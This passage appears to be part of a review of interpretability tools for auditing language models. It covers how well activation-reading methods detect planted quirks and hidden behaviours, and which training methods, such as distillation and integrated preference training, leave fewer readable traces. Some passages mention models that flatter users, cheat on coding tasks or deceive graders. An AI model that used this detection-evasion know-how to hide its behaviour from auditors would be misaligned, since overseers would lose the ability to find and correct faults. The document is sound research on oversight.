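This fits a more general argument in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that reading activations can beat reading the transcript only when the activations hold information that the transcript lacks. Planted secrets meet this condition almost by design, since a secret word may be active in the model without appearing in the prompt. But the cause of Gemma's coding error was in the prompt, and the hard part was working out which of the prompt's many details mattered.

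The predictor did use the tools. In one case from an earlier run, Gemma had been asked to recommend a model for a chatbot and chose one that cannot generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that reminding Gemma that the chatbot must reply in natural language would change the recommendation. The NLA descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can write from those that cannot, so the predictor lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. The reminder did not change the recommendation.

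In another case the NLA misled the predictor. A user had asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool described in the prompt. xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. The predictor therefore attributed the choice of channel to xqc's fame and lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing the default did matter.

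Overall, the tools pushed predictions towards "this edit will have no effect". More than 80% of the NLA's changes to the predictor's answers were in this direction, for both true and false claims. The predictor became more sceptical but no better at telling true claims from false, which is why the gain in accuracy on false claims reported above roughly cancelled the loss on true ones.

### Would better tools help?

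Either the activations do not contain the missing link, or current tools fail to extract it. It would not be surprising if the activations lacked it, because an activation records what a model computed on one prompt, and what the model would have computed on a different prompt also depends on the weights.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) provide some evidence in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to answer 31 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked by a black square. The mark was on the correct answer in the first 30 questions and on a wrong answer in the last. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. They also asked a judge to determine from an NLA description whether the mark had caused the error.

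Bazzani and Mossing also built a better NLA, which reads many layers and earlier tokens and, late in training, is rewarded for true statements. It beat the standard version on most of their tests, but not on this one. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would otherwise have done, and that NLAs may already report the information that is there. The test used only one small model and one kind of hint, so this is far from settled.

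*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a contrasting result. It describes an "observer", a separate role that shares the target model's weights and learns to answer questions about the target's behaviour, partly from CHIVE-style data. On five tests of misbehaviour, such as flattery and cheating on programming tasks, the observer averaged an AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for another model reading the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models trained on the same data, but without the target's weights, scored 0.684 and 0.647. The target's own computation may therefore contain useful evidence that an activation oracle does not recover.

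However, these scores come from answers given without reasoning. When the methods could reason first, the observer only roughly matched a strong transcript reader. Karvonen and colleagues also found no such advantage on their task. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about one of the two models, then did the same with data about the other. The model learning about itself never did better than the other. The two studies used different models and asked different questions, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

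### How much the negative result shows

The test covers only tools that read from the model without editing its prompt or activations. The researchers ruled out editing the prompt because it would amount to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict, and editing the activations because it would come close to that. The result therefore does not directly apply to steering, or to methods that copy activations from one run into another to see what changes.

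The best achievable score is also unknown. If some effects can't be predicted without trying the edit, a tool may have little room to improve on a score of 0.81. When the claims that the filters removed were put back, Qwen3.5-397B, after training on CHIVE data about itself, beat Opus by 0.033 AUC at predicting its own behaviour, which suggests some room for improvement on those claims. The three tools still did not improve predictions on the unfiltered claims about Gemma. On the claims that passed the filters, training brought Qwen level with Opus but not clearly above it, so there may be little room to improve there.

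Another limitation is that the predictor was far more capable than the models it studied. A frontier model reading the output of an 8-billion- or 27-billion-parameter model can probably see most of what went wrong without help. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B was better at identifying things such as when a book was written from NLA descriptions than from the text itself, but Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. A developer auditing its best model has no more capable model to read the output. A tool that adds nothing when Opus studies Gemma might still help Opus study an equally capable model, but CHIVE does not test this.

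A more basic objection is that nobody needs a tool for this job, because anyone who can sample from the model can run the edit themselves. Karvonen and colleagues accept this but argue that the problem is hard to avoid, because testing a tool requires known answers, and if researchers can find those by experiment, so can everyone else. They see CHIVE as a stand-in for cases where no clean experiment exists, such as whether a model behaved well only because it privately suspected it was being tested.

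In a note included with Karvonen and colleagues' post, Samuel Marks, who supervised the study, considered it a fair test on which the tools could plausibly have helped, and their failure "a negative update" on their usefulness and reliability. But Marks had always expected the tools to be most valuable where experiments on the input are difficult or impossible, and the way CHIVE was built excludes such cases.

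This defence is reasonable but convenient, because nobody can easily check whether the tools are right in those cases. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the behaviours there might be easier to read, since an intention to deceive a grader, for example, may have a clearer representation than a slip over parameter names. They still conclude that causal claims based on the tools, including those in Anthropic's pre-release reports, should count only as "suggestive evidence". Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which uses these tools regularly, so they had little reason to want this result.

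### Tools for suggesting explanations

Defenders of NLAs and activation oracles often say the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which a researcher then tests by other means. On this view, CHIVE tests the wrong skill, because it supplies the hypothesis, which then only has to be judged true or false.

Karvonen and colleagues answer this using the four case studies in the paper that introduced NLAs, which are among the few public examples of researchers using such a tool to find the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training data predates the NLA paper, and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses at the cause. The table shows how many of the ten attempts had the cause as the first guess, and how many had it among the first three.

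| Behaviour | Cause found with the NLA | Opus 4.1: first / top three | Opus 4.5: first / top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Training examples with translated prompts but untranslated replies | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong result and reports the right one | The model had already worked out the answer | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | It picks a candidate rhyme before starting the line | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
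| Keeps giving a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicts | It had memorized a wrong answer in training | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

A good guess was therefore possible without any tool. This evidence is weak because there are only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which could have influenced their wording. It also doesn't show that the NLA was useless in these cases, since a tool helps if it singles out one of three plausible guesses. However, CHIVE measures this same skill, and the NLA gave no uplift on it.

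Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model could nearly always produce a roughly correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses, which would make choosing between guesses the harder part. This does not necessarily contradict AuditBench, where Sheshadri and colleagues found that thinking of the right hypothesis was harder than checking it, because an AuditBench agent does not know what the model does wrong. In CHIVE, the odd behaviour is already known and only its cause is missing. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may still help to suggest what a model's hidden habit is, or to scan many conversations for anything unusual.

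### Finding what changed between two models

One way to look for unknown behaviours is model diffing, which looks for differences between two models, often an old and a new version. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares a method based on an SAE with one that needs only ordinary language models. Both methods work from the two models' written answers. The SAE belongs to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, which reads those answers, so the study compares a complex tool with a simpler one but doesn't test whether white-box access helps.

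Both methods start with two models' answers to the same 1,000 WildChat prompts. In the simpler method, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and Gemini summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model gives shorter answers". The SAE method, which Kempf and colleagues adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, finds features that are active much more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Gemini then relabels those features and turns them into hypotheses.

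The researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw both answers without knowing which model the hypothesis referred to, and decided which answer showed the behaviour more strongly, if either did. This gives two scores:

frequency = pairs where the judge picks an answer / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where it picks the predicted model / pairs where it picks an answer

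For example, the simpler method proposed that a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice gives unethical or dangerous advice. This hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, because few of the prompts gave the model an opportunity to give such advice. Other language models also rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on how interesting it was and on how abstract it was.

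Two of the three comparisons involved planted behaviours. One compared the altered Qwen model with its original, and the other compared Gemma-2-9B with a version trained to assume that every user is a woman. Average accuracy was above 87% for both methods on both pairs. On Qwen, the SAE's hypotheses scored slightly higher for interestingness, at 2.71 against 2.24. Only the simpler method detected that the altered Qwen model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

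The third comparison was between the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview of a newer one. Nobody had planted a difference between them, and here the SAE method was more accurate, at 72.3% against 63.4% for the simpler method. Kempf and colleagues regard the two methods as closely matched overall, but this result doesn't support the idea that complex tools do worse against simple ones as models become more realistic. Both methods detected that the preview used more tables, and a direct count found them in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7% for the stable version. The SAE method's output described this as more use of the characters that draw tables, while the simpler method's output described it as presenting information in an organized way.

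The methods differed most in how abstract their hypotheses were. The simpler method's hypotheses averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 for abstraction, and the SAE method's between 2.4 and 3.5. More abstract hypotheses are not always better, since someone looking for a formatting fault would want to know about the characters. Only the SAE method's hypotheses explicitly mentioned that the preview used more mathematical notation. None of the scores measures how many real differences a method missed.

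Both methods missed the main difference between the two Gemma models, the assumption that the user is a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal it. When the researchers sampled 200 more answers to each of these prompts from both models, fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, and the altered model made that assumption no more often than the original. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption. Cywiński and colleagues' auditor usually found it with an SAE, but it had been told to guess the user's gender.

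## Does planting a behaviour make it unusually easy to read from inside?

The tools that added nothing on released models had looked more useful on models with planted behaviours, perhaps partly because of the planting. *Narrow finetuning is different* points out that narrow fine-tuning leaves most of the model's other behaviour unconstrained, so it can have odd side effects. If one of them is that the planted subject stays active in unrelated conversations, a tool could find it easily and still be of little use on a normally trained model.

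### The same shift on every text

Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues looked for this side effect in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran a fine-tuned model and its original on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference between their activations at the middle layer:

d = mean(h_tuned − h_original)

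They computed a separate d for each of the first five tokens. On any one text, the difference between the two models partly reflects what that text is about. Averaged over 10,000 unrelated texts, these effects mostly cancel, and d keeps whatever the fine-tuning added across all of them. This makes d a difference-in-means vector that compares two models instead of two kinds of text.

The researchers then translated d into words. Their better method, Patchscope, gives the model a prompt of repeated words ("man → man", "hello → hello"), replaces the activation at the final token with a scaled copy of d, and records which words the model predicts next. Depending on the type of model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

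They also steered the fine-tuned model with d while it answered everyday requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When they asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered a "cozy cat coffee". A model trained on false facts about baking answered the same request with a cake recipe.

To measure how much this helps an auditor, they gave the words and the steered answers to an investigator agent based on GPT-5. The agent had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning, and a second model graded its description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required specific details. The test covered 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give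 one kind of bad advice, six were Taboo models, which give hints about a secret word, and one was the cat lover.

| What the agent could use | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vectors, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Difference vectors, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The chat-only agent could question both the original and the fine-tuned model, and it saw their normal answers to the prompts used for steering. However, it could not ask follow-up questions in the same conversation or use prefilling or persona sampling. The large gap shows that the difference vectors contain a lot of information that ordinary questions don't reveal, but a better black-box tool might have found more of it. The chat-only agent did very well on the Taboo models because they openly say that they are playing a guessing game.

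The method that did so well here takes one subtraction and one average, about as simple as a white-box method can be. If it can reveal a planted subject from unrelated text, an elaborate tool's success on the same model is weak evidence that the tool's complexity was necessary.

### Overfitting, and how to dilute it

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can predict the documents slightly better by always representing cake, and training doesn't penalise it for doing so on other text.

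They tested this by removing the trace. Let u be d scaled to length 1. While the fine-tuned model runs, its activation along u can be reset to the original model's value, with everything else left alone:

h′ = h_tuned − [u · (h_tuned − h_original)] u

If the overfitting explanation is right, this should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three small models tested. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two. In the third, a Gemma model, they got slightly worse, but edits along arbitrary directions had a similar effect, so that result is little evidence for or against the explanation.

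The explanation also implies that broader training should leave less of a trace, and it did. The researchers found no clear trace of chat training when they compared three pretrained models with their chat versions. Three image-reading models, which other researchers had adapted to medical, food and satellite pictures, fell in between. Their training data was more varied than the model organisms' data, and it left faint traces that were sometimes enough for the agent to describe the training.

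A narrow trace can also mask a broad one. In a further test, the researchers subtracted the activations of the model before chat training, so that d reflected both the chat training and the false facts. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before.

One remedy is to mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. With 40,000 false-fact documents, adding 4,000 pieces of web text weakened the trace considerably, and at equal amounts no agent's average grade rose above 2. However, the models also learned the false facts less well. This was worst in Llama 3.2 1B, where the smallest amount of web text reduced the trace to the baseline level but also reduced belief in the false facts. Training on fewer documents had the same two effects. Some of the improvement may therefore come from planting a weaker behaviour, which would be harder to find by any method.

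Dilution was also less effective on the models trained to give bad advice. Even after the researchers mixed in unrelated chats, agents with the difference vectors did better than a chat-only agent with 50 questions.

### A rule made for a hidden word

The Taboo models are an example of a testbed on which a very simple detection rule can succeed. Each model represents its secret word but never writes it, so an auditor can list the concepts active in the model, cross out those that appear in the text, and read what is left.

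Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) introduced these models in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* and used almost exactly this rule. They applied the logit lens at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, averaged each word's probability over the model's reply, and excluded the words the model had written. With five guesses per reply, the rule found the secret in at least one of ten replies for 75% of the models. An SAE used in much the same way found it for 55%, and asking directly for the word never worked.

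The researchers chose layer 32 because the secret word often showed up there, but an auditor without the answer could not have known this. Each secret was also a single token, and the logit lens outputs single tokens. Despite these advantages, the logit lens did worse than a second language model that simply read the hints and guessed. With only one guess per reply, the second model found the word at least once in ten replies for 95% of the models. Cywiński and colleagues give this result little weight because they think guessing from hints is unlikely to work on a model with a concealed objective. That seems right, but it is also doubtful that their own rule would work on such a model.

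*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces the crossing-out step with a comparison between models. It divides activations into regions and keeps those that a Taboo model's activations enter during the game but the original model's do not. It uses only the activations at two formatting tokens at the start of each reply, before the model has written anything in that turn. In 17 of 21 models, at least one of these regions had the secret word among its four closest words, and in 12 it was the closest.

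Both versions of the rule depend on the planted concept being active across many conversations and missing from the text or from the original model. An ordinary fault may not meet these conditions. For example, the parameter names that caused Gemma's coding error were in the prompt, so a rule that discards whatever appears in the text would have discarded the cause.

### Three quirks and seven recipes

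If the traces come from the way researchers plant a behaviour, the same behaviour planted differently should be easier or harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on three harmless quirks. One set of models treated eight false claims about baking cakes as true, including that the oven should be at 450°F. A second set favoured Italian dishes when the subject was food, and a third brought up submarines in military contexts.

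The researchers planted each quirk in seven ways. Six train a finished model further with transcript distillation (TD), synthetic documents (SDF) or direct preference optimisation (DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, is meant to be more realistic. They took a version of OLMo2-1B from before its preference training, put the quirk into less than 2.5% of that stage's roughly 378,000 answer pairs, and reran the whole stage. The model then learns the quirk along with everything else at that stage, as it might if a developer's data happened to contain it. They could do this because OLMo's training data is public. Gemma 3 1B's data is not, so they added their own preference-training stage for that model.

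This produced 61 models, including repeats with different data. The researchers made 96 more by distillation, which trains a clean model (the student) on the answers of a model that already has the quirk (the teacher). The teacher and student always came from different model families. A student built on the same model as its teacher can acquire traits from data with no mention of them, which is how the cat-loving model got its preference from numbers.

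AuditBench had already found large differences between training methods, but it had not matched how often its models showed their behaviours. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the versions of each quirk showed it at similar rates. In the OLMo models, the rates were mostly around 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 75–80% for submarines. The submarine figure is less extreme than it looks, because unaltered OLMo already mentioned submarines in 21% of its answers to military prompts.

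The test of activation oracles used 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk. For these prompts, an oracle received the altered model's activations minus the reference model's and answered general questions about the differences. A second language model guessed the quirk from the oracle's answers, and judges checked the guess. The reported result comes from the better of two layers, which slightly favours the oracle.

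| How the model got its quirk | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a trained teacher, all | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a TD teacher | 28.9% |
| Distillation from an SDF teacher | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a DPO teacher | 5.6% |

These are large differences between models that show the same quirks about equally often. The 5.6% may be barely above chance, since the researchers' upper estimates of how often a judge would credit an oracle by accident ranged from zero to 6.4%. Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest scores in nearly every set of models, both for oracles and for steering with activation differences. The logit lens was an exception on the Italian-food models.

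Distillation also takes much less compute than integrated DPO, which took four high-end chips about four hours per model. Students of ordinary DPO teachers, which need no access to the original training data, were at least as hard to read, at 6.0%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a student doesn't pick up the unnatural style of its teacher's training data because it learns the quirk only from the teacher's otherwise normal answers.

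One group of students does not fit this explanation well. Their teachers had no special training and showed the quirk only because a prompt told them to. These teachers' answers should have been at least as natural, yet oracles read their students unusually well. This evidence is messy, because the prompted teachers also showed the quirk in up to 12.5% of unrelated conversations, and some of their students revealed it in ordinary answers.

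### When dilution does not help

Mixing in unrelated data did not consistently make the quirks harder to read, although Minder and colleagues' evidence suggested it would. Szablewski and colleagues could compare mixed and unmixed versions in eight cases with activation oracles on OLMo. Mixing clearly lowered accuracy in two cases, raised it in two and made almost no difference in four. Among the distilled models, it lowered accuracy by an average of 17.4 points for students of TD teachers, raised it by 9.8 points for students of SDF teachers, and hardly affected students of DPO teachers.

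The two studies may disagree because they held different things constant. Minder and colleagues kept the number of false-fact documents fixed and let the planted belief weaken, while Szablewski and colleagues kept the expression rate fixed, which often meant training for longer. For the cake quirk planted in OLMo with DPO, the unmixed version was trained on 2,688 examples and the mixed version on 13,504. Half of the mixed version's examples were unrelated to the quirk, but it was still trained on about two and a half times as many quirk examples as the unmixed version. This extra training could restore some of the trace that mixing removed.

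The earlier result also rests on different tools, Patchscope and steering, while the eight comparisons use oracles. Where the logit lens gave usable scores in the later study, the mixed models did tend to be somewhat harder to read. Much of the unrelated data in that study also came from a set in which about 36% of the entries were duplicates, so it was less varied than intended. Mixing may still be worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee a harder test.

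### A different winner on every model

No training method always gave the most readable models, so researchers can't simply allow for the method used. The ranking of the methods changed from quirk to quirk, and often between OLMo and Gemma too. The two model families gave similar rankings for Italian food but substantially different ones for the cake facts.

The order of the training methods could even reverse between neighbouring layers. For the submarine quirk in OLMo, Szablewski and colleagues added up the probability that the logit lens gave to relevant words. At the second-to-last layer, the model trained by unmixed TD had the lowest total of the five methods, at 0.003, against 0.101 for unmixed DPO. At the last layer it had the highest, at 0.687, against 0.208. A researcher who tested only one layer of OLMo could therefore have ranked unmixed TD either lowest or highest.

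The source of the data also mattered. The researchers planted the submarine quirk again, using examples written entirely by a language model instead of rewritten answers from an existing dataset. The new models were generally harder to read, but how much harder varied widely.

Chance in training probably does not explain these differences. Three versions of each OLMo cake model, trained on the same data in different orders, gave similar scores. This check would be more convincing on another quirk, because the tools found little in the cake models, so their scores had little room to vary.

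All the scores so far come from comparing a model with a reference version that lacks the quirk. Without a reference, the oracles and the logit lens usually did worse, and the order of the methods changed again. On the Italian-food models, the large differences in oracle accuracy between training methods almost disappeared. Szablewski and colleagues worry that many frontier models have no natural reference version. The developer will at least have earlier checkpoints, and Minder and colleagues could still detect their trace when they used a much earlier checkpoint as the reference. But that trace came from narrow fine-tuning, the kind most likely to remain detectable.

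SAEs did poorly even with a reference model. For the Gemma versions, the researchers calculated what share of the features strengthened by fine-tuning had labels related to the quirk. With unrelated prompts, only one of 12 models exceeded the level expected from noise, and barely (6.2% against 5.7%). With prompts about military matters, all five submarine models exceeded that level, but an auditor would first have to know to ask about the military. The test used a single SAE at one layer, so it is better evidence that conditional quirks are hard to find when nothing triggers them than that SAEs work poorly in general.

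### Harder for which auditor?

These results make a high white-box score on a single model organism hard to interpret, because the same tool might have failed on a model with the same quirk but different training. The more realistic training method also usually gave lower scores, which supports the suspicion that common testbeds make tools that read activations look better than they are. Distilled models are cheap to make and hard to read, but nobody has shown that they resemble a model that picked up a bad habit in ordinary training.

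These results do not show that common testbeds rank white-box tools too high against black-box ones. That would require black-box tools to lose less than white-box tools when the training method changes, and Szablewski and colleagues ran only a basic black-box check. A language model read the altered models' ordinary answers to 20 prompts unrelated to the quirks and tried to guess what was odd. It nearly always failed, as the researchers intended. It did too well on the OLMo submarine models trained on synthetic documents, so they left all submarine models trained that way out of their main results. The language model could not ask its own questions or use prefilling or persona sampling.

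Black-box tools may lose less. Because the expression rates match, an auditor who asks about war should see submarines about as often whichever way the model was trained, while oracle accuracy varies enormously. But the auditor has to think of asking about war. The black-box tools that did best on AuditBench sometimes succeeded by having the model reproduce its training material, and a distilled model or one with integrated training may have much less of that to reproduce. Running those tools on the 157 models, most of which are public, would test this fairly directly.

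The models are also very small, at about a billion parameters, and their quirks are much simpler than deception or a hidden aim. Larger models might represent such things more clearly, or spread them over so many activations that no simple trace remains. Integrated DPO also changed only one late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect that a behaviour learned earlier, for example in pretraining, would be even harder to detect, but they did not test this.

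## Were the early wins due to weak comparisons?

A weak comparison can make a tool look better than it is, and so can the way researchers train a model organism. Many complex tools may never have beaten a good simple method, in which case they had no advantage to lose when the models became more realistic. An early study can show a false advantage if nobody tuned the baseline, if the score does not track usefulness, if the researchers used the test data to pick the best of many variants, or if they put far more effort into their own tool.

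If a gain came from a weak baseline, a better baseline should remove it on the original test. SAE probes on long texts lost most of their apparent lead once ordinary probes could also use every token. A gain that depended on the test model should instead show up as worse results for the tool itself on a different model. Activation oracles did far worse on Szablewski and colleagues' integrated-DPO models than on their other directly trained models. A weak baseline cannot explain that drop, because the oracle's accuracy doesn't depend on a baseline.

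### Baselines that nobody tuned

Other fields have had this problem for years. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural networks for recommending products or articles, all from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce only seven. They then tuned several simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, by trying 35 settings of each. Six of the seven networks often lost to these methods. The seventh clearly beat them, but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

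The paper behind one of the six reported the best settings for its own network but not how the baselines were tuned. On one dataset, a rule that recommends the same popular items to everyone put the right item in its top five 54% of the time, against 42% for the network. The original paper did not include this rule in its comparisons. In a follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

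McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found a similar pattern in physics. They reviewed 76 papers that claimed to solve equations for fluids and related systems more efficiently with machine learning than with standard numerical methods. Sixty used a weak baseline. Some chose a slow standard method, and others ran the standard method at much higher accuracy than the neural network achieved, which made it needlessly slow.

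McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and machine learning kept an advantage in three, though a smaller one. Two speed-ups fell from about 1,000 times to seven times, and a method that had needed four to eight times fewer numbers to describe the solution now needed two to four times fewer. The ten comparisons came mostly from highly cited papers, so three in ten is not a reliable estimate for the whole field.

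Negative results were also rare. Of 82 papers that compared speed, only four reported that machine learning did worse. McGreivy and Hakim also sampled 60 papers on a type of neural network known to be slower than standard methods, and only seven mentioned how its efficiency compared. When negative results go unreported, the published results can be almost all positive even if the methods usually do worse than standard ones.

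Given this history, it is reasonable to suspect weak baselines in interpretability, but each case still needs checking. For example, the chat-only agent may have been a weak baseline for Minder and colleagues' difference vectors, but nobody has shown that a stronger one would have done as well.

### Scores that do not track usefulness

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. One is explained variance, which measures how well an SAE rebuilds activations:

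explained variance = 1 − mean ‖h − ĥ‖² / mean ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a good score means an SAE has found the right features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time and some active much more often than others. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with one of the SAE's directions was above 0.8, where 1 means the two point the same way.

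In the February 2026 version, two popular SAE designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% and 7% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. When every direction was equally common, each design recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions and still explained 67% of the variance. This is possible because training rewards an SAE for rebuilding the activation from a few features, and many sets of wrong directions can do that fairly well.

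In this case the complex tool looked worse on a synthetic testbed, although the data consisted of sparse sums of directions, exactly as SAEs assume. But the result depends on the SAE's design. The later version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for the machine-learning conference ICML, adds a design called TopK, which recovered 43% of the directions in the more realistic setting and 99.9% when all were equally common. Its abstract therefore reports that "three out of four" designs recover only 7–9%. The abstract also has a milder conclusion, that current scores cannot certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features, whereas the February abstract concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms.

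The researchers also trained SAEs on real activations and compared them with versions that had some parts fixed at random. One version had random decoder directions, and another had random encoder directions. A "soft-frozen" version could adjust its decoder directions, but only while their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs:

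| SAE | Explained variance | Probe on one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probe score is accuracy at tasks such as identifying a profession, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing SAE features can alter one fact in the model's answers without altering others, such as changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping French as its language.

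Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, each baseline score comes from whichever baseline did best on that measure. The probing score comes from the random decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline did about as well as the trained SAEs on both.

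The baselines are also only partly random. The version with a random decoder still trains its encoder, and a probe reads only the encoder's output, so the random encoder is the better control for probing. It scored 0.638. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal, since a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point. Raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts this 0.6 to about 0.31. The editing score then fell only to 0.681, so it seems to depend surprisingly little on learned decoder directions.

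The later version tests significance on two Gemma layers and one Llama layer. Trained SAEs did significantly better than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three runs, so the other comparisons are weak evidence that the two perform equally well. The editing results from the second Gemma layer and from Llama are hard to interpret because even trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Training usually helps, but a high score on its own is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's real features.

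*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found worse problems in SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests. At some settings, two of its scores fall as the SAE trains, which would suggest an untrained SAE is better. One of these scores measures how well removing features corrects a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male. On synthetic data, it ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Sparse probing tracked the true quality of SAEs much better, and the version using Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets was the most reliable score in the audit.

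Better ways to score SAEs may be possible where people have labelled the concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of image models, reports a score that drops to almost zero for an untrained SAE or random activations. But an untrained SAE is probably easier to detect than Korznikov and colleagues' partly trained ones.

The idea of checking a tool against a random model is older than SAEs. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its answer. They replaced the model's weights with random numbers and, in a separate test, trained the model on shuffled labels. A map that explains what the model has learned should change in both cases. Gradients and GradCAM passed, but Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed. The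 maps from the failed methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. People had found these maps convincing because they outlined the object in the picture.

### The best of twenty variants

Even a sound score can mislead when researchers try many variants of a tool and report the best one. Suppose that 20 variants all have a true AUC of 0.80, the same as the baseline, and that each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, or one AUC point. On average, the highest of 20 such errors is 1.87 standard deviations above zero:

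expected best score = 0.80 + 1.87 × 0.01 ≈ 0.819

The best of the 20 variants looks about 1.9 points better than the baseline but is actually no better. The chance that at least one variant scores a point or more above its true value is 1 − 0.841²⁰, or about 97%. The expected bias grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 1.2 points for 5 to 2.5 for 100. It is smaller if the variants share some of their error, as they usually do when they are tested on the same texts. If half of the variance is shared, the expected bias for 20 variants falls to about 1.3 points.

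Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the variant on one set of data and scoring it on another, as Kantamneni and colleagues did. Choosing and scoring on the same data is risky when the real differences are small, as they often are between SAE designs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* compares four variants of one design, each trained from three random starting points. On nine of the 34 scores, each starting point gave a different winner. A researcher who trained each variant once would have picked a winner on those scores largely by luck. Testing on new texts would not fully solve this, because some of the luck comes from training.

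### Unequal effort

Researchers usually know their own tool better than the baseline and care more about making it work. If the tool gives odd results, they look for a bug or change the set-up, but they may accept odd results from a baseline. Potts (2026), who helped create AxBench, argues in *Methodological disaster zone* that when SAEs don't produce the features researchers expect, the researchers adjust the set-up and try again. Potts calls this an informal kind of supervised learning, although a main selling point of SAEs is that they learn without supervision.

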